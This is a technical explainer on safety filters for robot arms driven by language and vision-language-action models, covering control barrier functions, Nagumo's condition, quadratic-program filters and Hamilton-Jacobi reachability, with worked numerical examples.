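# Safety envelopes and corrective controllers for robots driven by language models

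## How language models move robots, and where a safety filter acts

A safety filter is a controller that sits between the software that decides how a robot should move and the motors that move it. It checks every motion command, passes on unchanged those that keep the robot within a set of permitted states, and alters, blocks or replaces the rest. Control engineers can prove, under stated assumptions, that a robot with such a filter never leaves the permitted states. They developed most of this theory for machines whose controllers they could inspect, and now apply it to robots driven by language models and related neural networks, which have no such guarantee of their own. Measurements on these robots have not yet fully confirmed what the proofs predict.

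### State, command and feedback

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines a robot's *state* as the collection of variables that suffices to predict what the robot and its surroundings will do next. For a seven-jointed arm fixed to a kitchen table, the state includes the angle and speed of each joint and the position and speed of a person's hand reaching across the table. A *command* is whatever the software can set at each control cycle, such as a target speed for every joint. Sensors measure the state, the software computes a command, the motors carry it out, and the sensors measure again. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a closed loop because each action changes what the sensors measure next.

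The *safe set*, or safety envelope, excludes states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but no command can prevent a failure. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. An arm swinging at full speed two centimetres from a glass is also in an unsafe state.

Most learned robot software commands positions and leaves force to the layers beneath. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, describe those layers as a stack of servo loops. A joint controller running at up to 1,000 cycles a second compares the target position with the actual one and applies torque that grows with the difference. If a glass or a person's wrist is between the arm and its target, the arm pushes harder until something yields or a limit trips, because the servo cannot distinguish an obstacle from intended contact.

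### Two ways for a language model to drive the arm

In the older arrangement, the language model plans and other software produces the motion. SayCan, an early example, uses a language model to pick the next step from the robot's existing skills, and weighs each candidate by a learned estimate of whether it is feasible in the current scene. In Code as Policies, the model writes a short program that calls existing perception and control functions. VoxPoser converts the model's output into a three-dimensional map of values that guides the motion. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) groups all three with later systems that give the planner feedback or finer tools.

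Alternatively, the model can output the motion itself. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, identify the turning point for this approach as RT-2, a Google DeepMind model that treats robot actions as tokens, the units in which a language model writes text. A *vision-language-action (VLA) model* takes camera images, a written instruction and often joint readings, and outputs numbers that specify either joint targets or a position and orientation for the gripper. OpenVLA and the π0 family are widely used examples.

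Most VLA models learn by imitation. People steer a robot through a task by remote control, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces their actions from the same images and instructions. This objective doesn't penalise collisions directly, so the model learns to avoid them only to the extent that the demonstrations show avoidance. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLPSA*, a filter study from Caltech, that a VLA model has no input that represents free space and no mechanism that enforces a constraint outside its training data. They fine-tuned their own policy on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl, none of which contained an obstacle.

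General-purpose models have recently begun to issue motion commands too. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) describes experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sends gripper poses to an arm through software tools. In other experiments, it reviews and corrects the actions of π0.5, a VLA model. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, tested nine such models on six tasks with physical arms. The models could manipulate objects, but not precisely or efficiently enough to finish the tasks within a practical number of actions.

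Agarwal (2026) notes in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* that a filter that acts only on the commanded motion does not depend on the kind of model that produced the command.

### Action chunks and clock rates

One call to a VLA model takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, according to Zhang and Deng, but the joint controllers need a new target at least 50 times a second. Designers therefore have the model output an *action chunk*, a short sequence of commands based on a single observation. A chunk typically lasts half a second to two seconds, and the robot works through it before it needs the next one. New camera images do not affect the part of a chunk that the robot is executing. If someone slides a cup into the arm's path, only the servo loops react, and they do so by holding the arm to the commanded positions.

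*LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark of how hardware settings affect VLA models, distinguishes how often a robot acts from how often its network runs. With control at 20 Hz (20 steps a second), a variant of OpenVLA executes one action every 50 milliseconds, but its network runs once per eight-action chunk, or every 400 milliseconds. At 5 Hz, the network runs every 1.6 seconds. Long intervals between runs can hurt performance as well as safety. At 100 Hz, π0.5 scored 0.929 when it replanned often and 0.490 when it had to execute every chunk in full.

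Published rates are easy to misread. *Robot Control Stack* (2025) gives about 5 Hz for OpenVLA and up to 50 Hz for π0, but *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025) warns that the frequency of the output trajectory is not the same as the frequency of control. A model can output 50 targets for each second of motion but take in new images only a few times in that second.

On a filtered arm, the policy typically updates 10 to 15 times a second (10 to 15 Hz), the filter runs at 100 to 150 Hz, and the motor loop runs at up to 1,000 Hz. Wilkinson and colleagues query their policy at 10 Hz and run the filter at 150 Hz on the physical arm, or 100 Hz in simulation. Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, recorded the images for their policy at 15 Hz on the same make of arm. Other set-ups use different rates. The UR3 arm in *Differentiate-and-Inject*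 (2026) runs natively at 125 Hz, so the software spreads each 40-millisecond action over five smaller steps. An earlier Caltech filter, in *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026), runs at 50 to 100 Hz, and Agarwal's runs at only 20 Hz, once per command.

The gap matters because people and objects keep moving between updates. A hand moving at one metre a second travels 10 centimetres between two policy calls at 10 Hz and 40 centimetres while a robot executes a 400-millisecond chunk, but less than 1 centimetre between two cycles of a 150 Hz filter. Wilkinson and colleagues filter individual commands because, they argue, a safety mechanism that acts only on whole chunks responds too slowly to something entering the workspace.

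Even a fast filter needs recent measurements of the obstacle's position. The Caltech obstacle map refreshes 40 times a second, so a hand moving at one metre a second travels 2.5 centimetres between updates. Agarwal's tracker updates the hazard's position four times a second, so the same hand would travel 25 centimetres, although the hazards in those simulations moved at only five centimetres a second.

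### Unsafe actuation

*Unsafe actuation* means executing a motion command that takes the robot out of its safe set, whatever instruction led to the command. Agarwal's example is a robot that reaches for a dish and knocks over a nearby glass with its forearm. The robot completes the task and its gripper goes where it should, so a filter that guards only the gripper would miss the collision.

If the arm carries a full cup of water over an open laptop, it creates a danger without touching anything. The danger comes from what the two objects are, so measuring the distance between the arm and its surroundings would not reveal it. Researchers call a rule against this kind of movement a semantic constraint. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a filter by Brunke and colleagues that enforces such constraints.

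An arm can also follow a perfectly good path too fast near a person. How fast is too fast depends on how quickly the robot can stop. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a literature review whose author heads a company in this field, works through the sum for a warehouse robot:

stopping distance = v·τ + v²/(2a) + margin

Here v is the speed, τ the delay between sensing and reacting, and a the braking deceleration. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.95 metres of clear space. If its view is blocked and the sensors can confirm only 0.8 metres are clear, the command is unsafe even if the route is sensible.

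### The parts of a filter

Hsu and colleagues find the same three parts in every safety filter: a monitor that tests the command, an intervention scheme that corrects it, and a fallback policy that can keep the robot safe without help from the task software. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a tutorial, uses the same division. In Or's warehouse, the monitor compares the stopping distance of 0.95 metres with 0.8 metres. The intervention scheme could cut the speed to 1.0 metre a second, which would reduce the stopping distance to 0.76 metres by the same formula. The fallback policy is to brake to a standstill.

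Filters differ mostly in what they do when a command fails the safety test. Some *alter* the command, keeping as much as possible of the nominal action, which is the command the policy issued. Filters based on control barrier functions, which limit how fast a robot may approach the edge of its safe set, do this by solving a small optimisation problem to find the nearest permitted command. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) uses a much cruder method. If a VLA model's command would move any arm joint more than 0.05 radians (about three degrees) in one control tick, the software scales down the movement of all six joints by the same factor, so the arm keeps its direction but moves more slowly. This cap uses no information about obstacles, so the arm could still hit a glass in its path, though at a lower speed.

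*Blocking* discards the command. A chatbot can refuse a request and do nothing further, but a moving arm has momentum, so blocking on a robot also needs a fallback command to bring it to rest. *Switching* replaces the nominal action with the fallback controller's command. A switching filter can wait to intervene until the robot reaches the edge of the safe set, which makes it very permissive, but Hsu and colleagues warn of chatter and erratic motion there if the policy keeps commanding the robot outwards. Designers can also mix the two approaches. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a filter that blends in a braking command at a fixed ratio once the room left for stopping falls below a threshold.

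*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) compares switching and altering filters on a robot moving a bag. Without a filter, the robot always lifted the bag and spilled it. The switching filter kept the bag low but allowed little movement along the table. The altering filter removed the unsafe part of the motion, so the robot slid the bag along the table.

Developers of experimental systems are most tempted to leave out the fallback. When no command satisfies all the constraints in Agarwal's filter, the implementation logs the event and executes the nominal action. The filter therefore gives no protection in those cases, and Agarwal acknowledges that this limits what the system guarantees.

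### Why refusal training does not bound motion

A language model trained to refuse harmful requests still needs a safety filter. Refusal training governs which instructions the model accepts, but it sets no maximum joint speed or minimum distance from a person when the robot carries them out. In an example from Or, the instruction "move to the target pallet" would pass any check for malicious content but still end in a collision if the robot's map is out of date. Li and colleagues add that no content filter can undo a physical action.

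Or's case rests on argument rather than measurement. It has some indirect support from Agarwal's simulations, in which π0.5 disturbed a nearby object in about two thirds of episodes while following ordinary household instructions. Those runs did not test refusal training, but they show that harmless instructions do not prevent unsafe motion. Fine-tuning on collision-free demonstrations acts more directly on the motion, but Agarwal notes that it depends on demonstrations that represent the relevant hazard.

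Leet and colleagues worry that people might use robot arms to make dangerous chemical or biological agents. A filter that only prevents collisions would allow this work as long as the arm didn't hit anything, so refusal training is still useful on a robot.

### Kinds of evidence

The case for filters rests partly on proofs. A proof can establish *forward invariance*, meaning that a system that starts in a set never leaves it. The proof applies only where its assumptions hold, but there it covers every situation, including untested ones. Agarwal's assumptions include a stationary hazard, exact geometry and commands that update continuously. The deployed system meets none of these, so Agarwal treats its drop in collisions as an empirical result.

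Component tests examine individual parts, such as the software that turns camera images into a region the robot must avoid. They locate faults well, but a robot whose parts all pass can still fail because of delays or mismatches between them. Simulated benchmarks run the whole system with and without the filter, often over many episodes (1,600 per configuration in Agarwal's static tests). Their weakness is that the simulator can be inaccurate. Wilkinson and colleagues found that theirs could report contact between objects that were visibly apart.

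Trials on physical robots include real sensors, delays and friction, but there are usually few of them. Agarwal ran 16 episodes with the filter and 16 without. Even with no collisions in 16 independent episodes, the true collision rate could be as high as about 17%, at 95% confidence. The only evidence from long use under working conditions comes from similar controllers in aircraft and factories, and those machines did not take their commands from a language model.

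## What barrier functions prove

Several filters for VLA models rely on the same short theorem. A *barrier function* h measures, from the robot's state, how much room the robot has before it leaves its safe set. If a filter limits how fast h can fall, h never drops below zero and the robot stays in the safe set.

The simplest example is a robot driving straight at a wall, with software that commands its velocity directly. The robot is 0.5 metres from the wall and its designers want it to stay at least 0.1 metres away. Here h is the distance to the wall minus this 0.1-metre margin, so h is 0.4 metres.

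### Nagumo's condition

The theorem goes back to the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo, who in 1942 found the condition under which solutions of a differential equation stay inside a given region. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) is an English version of his German paper. The condition is that at every point on the edge of the region, the motion must point inwards or along the edge. Interior points need no check, because a continuous path can't leave the region without crossing the edge.

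Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, an overview of the field, write the condition using a function h that is positive inside the region, zero on its edge and negative outside. The region is forward invariant exactly when

dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0

When the wall robot is exactly 0.1 metres from the wall, it must be standing still or backing away.

One of the condition's two technical requirements is that the gradient of h (the vector of its slopes in each direction) must not be zero on the edge. The cube of the robot's clearance, for instance, has the same sign as the clearance itself, but its rate of change at the edge is zero however fast the robot is moving, so a robot driving into the wall would pass the test.

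The equation of motion must also have only one solution from each starting point, because Nagumo's first theorem guarantees only that some solution stays in the region. Suppose the robot's depth p inside the margin grows at a rate of √p. At the edge, p and its rate are both zero, so the test is satisfied and p can stay at zero forever. But p = t²/4 is also a solution, in which the robot drifts into the margin. A later theorem in Nagumo's paper excludes such cases by limiting how much the velocity can differ between a point outside the region and the nearest point inside. Control engineers exclude them by requiring *Lipschitz continuity*, which means that a small change in the state changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

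### From a safety test to a control rule

Because Nagumo's condition applies only at the edge, it is a poor rule for a controller. The wall robot could drive at full speed until it reached the margin and would then have to stop instantly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) points out that controllers designed around the edge alone may chatter, as switching filters can.

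Engineers first extended the condition inwards to verify systems. In 2004, Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced *barrier certificates* for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches such as gear changes. In the notation used here, a certificate is a function h that is negative in every unsafe state, non-negative in every starting state and never decreases as the system runs. Finding such a function proves that the system can't reach an unsafe state, so engineers don't have to compute its trajectories. In 2007, Wieland and Allgöwer adapted the idea to systems that take commands, by requiring that there is always a command that keeps h from decreasing.

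A robot under that rule is safe but barely usable. From 0.5 metres away it could never move to 0.4 metres, although both positions are well clear of the margin. Ames, Xu and colleagues therefore let h fall, at a rate that shrinks as h does:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

α can be any increasing function that is zero at zero. The simplest choice is a constant multiple of h, and the constant is called the *barrier gain*. At the edge of the safe set, the right-hand side is zero and the condition reduces to Nagumo's. The 2016 paper also covers an older form of barrier, such as 1/h, which grows without limit near the edge. This growth is awkward for real-time software, and the older form has no meaning once the robot is outside the safe set.

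In principle, the new condition excludes no safe design if the safe set is bounded. Ames and colleagues proved in 2016 that if such a set is forward invariant, then h satisfies the condition for some α. This can fail if the set is unbounded. In their counterexample, the motion points inwards everywhere on the edge, but there is no limit to how fast h can fall just inside the edge. In practice, a designer fixes α in advance, and the filter will then slow down some motions that would have been safe.

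### Why the condition keeps the robot inside

The theory covers robots whose motion fits a *control-affine* model:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u

Here x is the state, u the command, f the motion when the command is zero, and g the effect of the command. "Affine" means that the command's contribution to the motion is proportional to the command. For the wall robot, f is zero and g is one, because the command is the velocity. Wilkinson and colleagues use the same model for a seven-jointed arm, with joint angles as the state and joint velocities as the command.

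By the chain rule, the rate of change of h is its gradient multiplied by the velocity of the state:

dh/dt = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)·u

The filter receives the current state as input, so the command u is the only unknown in the safety condition, which becomes a linear inequality in u. A function h is a *control barrier function* if, at every relevant state, at least one available command satisfies this inequality.

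The proof of forward invariance is short when α is a constant gain. Suppose the filter enforces dh/dt ≥ −α·h at every moment. Multiply h by the growing exponential e^(αt). By the product rule, the derivative of e^(αt)·h is e^(αt)·(dh/dt + α·h). The filter keeps the bracket from going negative, so e^(αt)·h never decreases, and at any later time t

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt)

The exponential is always positive. If h starts at zero or above, it stays there.

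For the wall robot, h shrinks at exactly the speed v at which the robot approaches, so the condition reduces to v ≤ α·h. With a gain of 2 per second and h at 0.4 metres, the speed limit is 0.8 metres a second. If the policy commands 1.2, the filter cuts the command to 0.8. The limit falls as the robot gets closer. If the policy keeps commanding 1.2, the robot drives at the limit and h decays exponentially, to 15 centimetres after half a second, 5 centimetres after one second and less than 1 centimetre after two. The robot therefore keeps approaching the margin without entering it.

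The gain decides how late and how hard the filter intervenes. For a robot that approaches from far away with a constant command of 1.2 metres a second:

| Barrier gain (per second) | Speed limit at 0.5 m from the wall | Distance from the wall where slowing begins | Deceleration at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 m/s | 1.3 m | 1.2 m/s² |
| 2 | 0.8 m/s | 0.7 m | 2.4 m/s² |
| 5 | 2.0 m/s | 0.34 m | 6.0 m/s² |

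A low gain makes the robot slow down early as it approaches objects it may need to work close to, while a high gain requires hard braking. The proof holds for any positive gain if the robot moves at the commanded velocity. But in a quadrotor example in *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models* (2024), too high a gain led to safety violations because the vehicle couldn't follow its commands closely enough.

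The inequality also makes a robot that has left the safe set move back towards it. If someone shoves the wall robot 5 centimetres into the margin, h is −0.05 metres, and with a gain of 2 the robot has to back away at 0.1 metres a second or faster. As part of the theorem, Ames, Coogan and colleagues state that the safe set is asymptotically stable, so nearby states converge to it. Wilkinson and colleagues rely on this property whenever their arm picks something up. Their filter treats a held object as part of the robot, so an object picked up from a table starts outside the safe set because it is touching the table.

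### Choosing the nearest permitted command

Of the commands that satisfy the condition, Ames and co-authors choose the one closest to the nominal action:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)·u ≥ −α·h

This is a *quadratic program*, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. Computers solve such programs quickly. According to the 2016 paper, related programs had already run at 200 to 1,000 cycles a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars.

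With one constraint and no limits on the command, the filter doesn't even need an optimiser. Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields*, write out the answer. For a velocity-controlled robot, the filter first calculates how far the nominal action is from breaking the condition:

ψ = ∇h·u_nom + α·h

If ψ is zero or positive, the command passes unchanged. If ψ is negative, the filter sends

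u = u_nom − ψ·∇h / ‖∇h‖²

The gradient is the direction in which h rises fastest, so the smallest sufficient correction always lies along it.

A two-dimensional case shows the effect. Put the robot at the origin and the centre of an obstacle at (1, 0), in metres, with a keep-out radius of 0.5. As in Singletary and colleagues' examples, h is the distance to the centre minus the radius, which gives 0.5 metres. The gradient is (−1, 0), because the robot gains clearance fastest by moving directly away. With a gain of 1 per second and a nominal action of (1.0, 0.2) metres a second:

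ψ = −1.0 + 0.5 = −0.5

u = (1.0, 0.2) + 0.5·(−1, 0) = (0.5, 0.2)

The filter halves the speed towards the obstacle and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. A tenth of a second later, the robot is at about (0.05, 0.02) and the gradient has changed direction slightly, so the filter changes the same nominal action to (0.45, 0.21). If the policy keeps sending that nominal action, the robot curves round the obstacle.

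If the nominal action were (1.0, 0), the robot would slow down and stall in front of the obstacle. The theorem guarantees that the robot stays in the safe set, not that it finishes its task. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) combines barrier functions with another avoidance method to remove such stalling points.

That paper's version of the formula also includes the obstacle's velocity. The permitted closing speed in the example is 0.5 metres a second, so if the obstacle moves towards the robot at 0.3 metres a second, the robot may approach at 0.2 metres a second at most. If the obstacle moves towards it at 0.8 metres a second, the robot has to back away at 0.3 metres a second or faster.

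Comparing gains across papers is misleading unless their barrier functions h match. *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models* defines h using squared distances. In the two-dimensional example, this would make h equal 1² − 0.5² = 0.75 and double the length of its gradient, so a gain of 1 would permit 0.375 metres per second towards the obstacle instead of 0.5.

Singletary and colleagues compared this filter with artificial potential fields, an older method in which obstacles exert a virtual repulsive force on the robot. In their simulation, a robot had to get past two obstacles to reach a goal. Of the four ranges they tried for the repulsive force, two worked, one left the robot stuck and one made it oscillate. With the barrier filter, the robot reached the goal without oscillating at every gain they tried. The example is small and the robot knew exactly where the obstacles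 were, but it shows the benefit of a filter that does nothing until the condition is about to fail.

### Several constraints at once

Each extra obstacle adds an inequality to the quadratic program. In two dimensions, each inequality excludes all velocities on one side of a straight line, and the filter picks the nearest velocity that satisfies them all. Suppose the example has a second obstacle of the same radius, centred at (0, 0.6). Its h is 0.1 metres, so the robot may move upwards at no more than 0.1 metres a second, and the filter changes (1.0, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.1). The directions from the robot to the two obstacles are at right angles, so the corrections don't interact. At other angles, steering away from one obstacle can mean steering towards the other, so the solver has to handle the inequalities together.

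An arm needs many constraints even for a single obstacle, because any part of it can collide. Wilkinson and colleagues place sample points over the surface of the arm and any object it holds, and give each point its own inequality. The filter uses the arm's geometry to calculate how fast each point moves for a given set of joint velocities, so every inequality remains linear in the command. To protect the surface between sample points, they enlarge the obstacles by the spacing between the points.

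The program can also include the task as a goal that the filter may sacrifice. In 2016 Ames and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated cruise control. The car was supposed to reach 22 metres a second but stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front, which was travelling at 10 metres a second. Their program treated the gap as a strict constraint and the target speed as a soft one, which it could miss for a penalty. The car sped up to 22 metres a second on the open road and slowed to the other car's speed when it caught up. Wilkinson and colleagues do the same with a VLA model. They join the commands in an action chunk into a continuous path and make following it the soft constraint. They argue that filtering each command on its own would let errors build up as the arm moved away from the model's plan.

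Several constraints together may leave no permitted command. This can't happen to a velocity-controlled robot that is inside its safe set among stationary obstacles, because standing still keeps every h constant and so satisfies every inequality. But if an obstacle approaching from the right forces the robot to retreat left at no less than 0.3 metres a second, and a fixed obstacle on the left limits it to 0.2, no velocity satisfies both constraints.

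*Your Model Already Knows*, which has one constraint per obstacle, falls back on an emergency stop when its program has no solution. This is sensible, but the barrier proof doesn't cover it, because if stopping had satisfied all the constraints, the program would have had a solution. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) instead softens the barrier constraint and keeps the limits on the command strict, so its program always has a solution, but that solution may break the safety condition.

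### Commands that act through acceleration

Motors produce force, which changes velocity directly and position only through velocity. If the command to the wall robot is an acceleration a instead of a velocity, the rate of change of h is still −v, but v is now part of the state, and no choice of a can change it instantly. The filter therefore can't affect whether v ≤ α·h holds at a given moment. Control engineers say that h has *relative degree* two, meaning that the command first appears in its second derivative.

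A *high-order control barrier function* solves this by applying the same idea repeatedly. *Learning-based Parameterized Barrier Function for Safety-Critical Control of Unknown Systems* (2024) sets out the recursion. The designer starts with ψ₀ = h, defines ψ₁ = dψ₀/dt + α₁·ψ₀, and continues until the command appears. For the wall robot with both gains at 2 per second, the first step gives

ψ₁ = −v + 2h

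Keeping ψ₁ at zero or above is the old speed limit. The filter can't impose that limit directly, but it can control how fast ψ₁ falls, by requiring dψ₁/dt ≥ −2ψ₁. Written out in terms of the acceleration, this is

a ≤ 4h − 4v

When the robot is moving at 0.5 metres per second and h is 0.4 metres, its acceleration a can be at most −0.4 metres per second squared, so it must brake at least that hard.

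The guarantee now depends on the starting speed as well as the starting position. Ames, Coogan and colleagues require every function in the chain to start at zero or above. If the wall robot starts at 1.2 metres a second, h is still 0.4, but ψ₁ is −0.4. If the filter then enforces a ≤ 4h − 4v and the robot brakes no harder than it must, h equals 0.4·(1 − t)·e^(−2t). The robot crosses into the margin after one second and gets about a centimetre inside, even though it satisfies the inequality at every instant. Raising the first gain to 3 per second would prevent this, because ψ₁ would then start at zero.

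But a higher gain requires harder braking, here 3.6 metres per second squared. If the robot's brakes can manage only 2, no available command satisfies the filter, even though the robot could stop in 0.36 metres and has 0.4 available. In *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, Xiao and Belta (2019) introduced a general form of these barriers, recognised the conflict with control limits, and proposed adjusting the α functions to ease it.

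Alternatively, the designer can build the braking limit into h. For a lane-keeping system, Ames and colleagues (in the 2016 paper) subtracted the distance the car needs to stop its sideways drift. The equivalent for the wall robot is

h = clearance − v²/(2·a_max)

where a_max is the hardest braking available. At 1.2 metres a second, this gives 0.4 − 0.36 = 0.04 metres, which is positive, so the robot is still safe. Full braking keeps this h constant, so a permitted command always exists. The speed now appears in h itself, so the acceleration appears in its first derivative and the ordinary theory applies. The subtracted term is the same v²/(2a) as in Or's stopping distance for a warehouse robot. The difficulty is in finding such a formula for more complicated machines, and in 2016 Ames and colleagues described the general problem as open.

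High-order barriers also fail if the command has no effect at some states. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example in which the command's effect on the second derivative of h is proportional to one state variable. When that variable is zero, the command has no effect, and no choice of gains fixes this. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) uses a weaker definition that allows such points, but a permitted command must still exist there.

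Both Wilkinson and colleagues and *Your Model Already Knows* avoid the problem by filtering motion commands and leaving forces to the lower control layers. Their proofs therefore assume a robot that moves exactly as commanded. The guarantee holds for the real arm only to the extent that its low-level controller tracks those commands.

### What the theorem assumes

In the version that Ames and colleagues gave in 2019, the theorem has the following conditions:

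1. The robot's motion follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u, where f and g are Lipschitz continuous around every state.
2. The function h has a continuous derivative, and its gradient is not zero anywhere on the edge of the safe set.
3. At every state in a region that contains the safe set, at least one available command satisfies dh/dt ≥ −α(h).
4. The controller always issues such a command, and its output is a Lipschitz continuous function of the state.

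If all four conditions hold, a robot that starts in the safe set stays there for as long as its equation of motion has a solution. The 2016 paper had left out the condition on the gradient, although its proof depended on it.

The fourth condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the output of a quadratic program can change abruptly. The 2016 paper proved Lipschitz continuity for its own program without limits on the command, but could not guarantee it with them. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives further conditions for continuity and studies how well the guarantee holds when the model has errors. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) adds that the nominal controller must also be Lipschitz continuous in the state, which is not assured for a large neural network.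 Jumps at isolated moments, such as when a new action chunk arrives, matter less, because the safety argument can restart from the robot's current safe state.

The theorem applies to whichever states have h at zero or above, and none of the four conditions requires this "safe set" to be safe in the ordinary sense. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* therefore lists as a separate premise that the set must contain no failure states. If h is based on a glass position that is off by ten centimetres, the filter can keep h positive while the arm knocks the glass over.

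*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS, built at Tsinghua University, as the first filter for VLA models with such a proof. AEGIS encloses the gripper in one ellipsoid and an obstacle in another, and derives h from the distance between them. Since h is a valid barrier function, the robot starts with h above zero, and the quadratic program enforces the barrier condition, Nagumo's theorem implies that the ellipsoids never touch. The proof assumes that the software has assessed the hazard correctly, cleaned up the depth measurements precisely and represented the obstacle completely, so that each ellipsoid contains its object. It covers only the gripper and the one obstacle that a vision-language model has picked out as most critical, so it does not rule out the arm hitting a second obstacle or the elbow hitting the first.

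## What reachable sets and backup controllers prove

A barrier function limits how fast a robot may use up its clearance. Reachability analysis and backup controllers instead test whether the robot could still avoid every failure after a given command. The result depends on how hard the robot can brake, which a barrier function accounts for only if its designer includes that limit.

The wall robot passes this test in the state where the high-order barrier with a first gain of 3 per second permitted no command. The robot is moving at 1.2 metres per second and is 0.4 metres from its margin. Braking at its maximum of 2 metres per second squared, it can stop in 0.36 metres.

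### Safety as a game against the worst case

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the largest safe set for a given robot. It models safety as a game between a controller and a disturbance. The controller chooses commands that keep the robot away from failure. The disturbance represents whatever the motion model leaves out, such as wind, worn motors or a sloping floor, and always takes the most harmful value within stated limits.

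Rufus Isaacs pioneered the study of such games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s. According to Hsu and colleagues, he showed that a yes-or-no question, such as whether a pursuer catches an evader, has the same solution as a question of degree, such as how close the pursuer gets. Reachability analysis uses this conversion to calculate the smallest clearance the robot will ever have. The robot is safe if that clearance is zero or more.

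*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. One aircraft is the controller and the other is the disturbance, which can respond instantly to every command. This assumption gives the right worst case even for wind, which doesn't respond to commands, because whatever the controller does, one of the possible disturbances is the most harmful.

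The *value function* V gives the smallest future clearance from each state if both players do their best. Hsu and colleagues write its equation as

V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_d V_{k+1}(f(x, u, d)) }

Here g is the clearance in the current state, u the command, d the disturbance, and f(x, u, d) the state one time step later. The maximum picks the best command, and the minimum inside it picks the worst disturbance for that command. The outer minimum makes V the smallest clearance along the way, even if the robot has more room afterwards. The computation starts at the end of the look-ahead period, where V equals g, and works backwards one step at a time.

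For the wall robot with no disturbance, the best command is full braking. With time steps of 0.1 seconds, V is 0.40 metres with no look-ahead, 0.29 with one step, and then 0.20, 0.13, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04 with each further step. By the sixth step the robot has stopped, so looking further ahead does not change V. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, the value function for a small simulated race car settled after a look-ahead of five seconds.

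While the wall robot is moving towards the wall, the settled value is

V = clearance − v²/(2·a_max)

A designer could also derive this barrier function by hand, following Ames and colleagues' lane-keeping example. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes it from the equation of motion, so the method works even when nobody has found a formula for a machine's barrier function.

The tutorial gives the continuous-time equation, without a disturbance, as

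min{ −∂V/∂T + max_u ∇V·f(x, u), g(x) − V } = 0

where T is the look-ahead time and f is now the rate at which the state changes. Once V has settled, ∂V/∂T is zero. If the wall robot brakes at a rate b, V changes at a rate of −v + v·b/2. With the hardest braking available, b = 2, this is zero, so the formula for V solves the equation. Gentler braking makes V fall. To include a disturbance, Bansal and colleagues replace the maximum over commands with a maximum over commands of the minimum over disturbances.

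If the floor may slope by about two degrees, braking could weaken by 0.4 metres per second squared. The worst-case stopping distance becomes 0.45 metres, so V is −0.05. The robot would still stop in time if the floor were level, but no command guarantees that it will when the floor may slope. Bansal and colleagues call the states with negative V the *effective unsafe set*, because from those states the disturbance can cause a failure despite the best control. With 0.4 metres of clearance, this set begins at 1.26 metres a second on a level floor and at 1.13 if the floor may slope.

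Strictly, a *backward reachable set* contains the states from which the robot could be in a failure state exactly at the end of the look-ahead period. A *backward reachable tube* also includes states from which it could fail earlier in the period. Collision avoidance needs the tube, because an arm that hits a glass partway through the period has failed even if it is clear of the glass at the end.

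### Intervening only at the edge

A filter can be built directly from the value function V. The filter passes the nominal action if V would still be at or above zero afterward under the worst disturbance. Otherwise, it sends the command that maximizes the worst-case V.

A filter that overrides only commands that would take the robot out of the largest safe set interferes as little as any filter with the same guarantee can. Hsu and colleagues prove that such a filter separates safety from the task. Developers can train the policy without considering safety and build the filter without knowing the task, and the filtered robot can still reach the best task performance that safety allows.

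A robot approaching a wall at 1.2 metres a second keeps its full speed until it is 0.46 metres from the wall, then brakes as hard as it can and stops exactly at the margin. A barrier filter that applies the speed limit v ≤ α·h has to start braking earlier. With a gain α of 1.67 per second, the highest that keeps the required braking within 2 metres per second squared, the robot begins to slow 0.82 metres from the wall.

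The late intervention is abrupt. In the tutorial's race-car example, the best safe command always combines the hardest acceleration or braking with the hardest available turn. A switching filter that chatters at the edge jumps between these extremes and the nominal action.

Designers can get smoother motion by using V as a barrier function, which Hsu and colleagues show is valid if V has a continuous gradient. For the wall robot, the barrier condition becomes

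a ≤ −2 + 2·α·V/v

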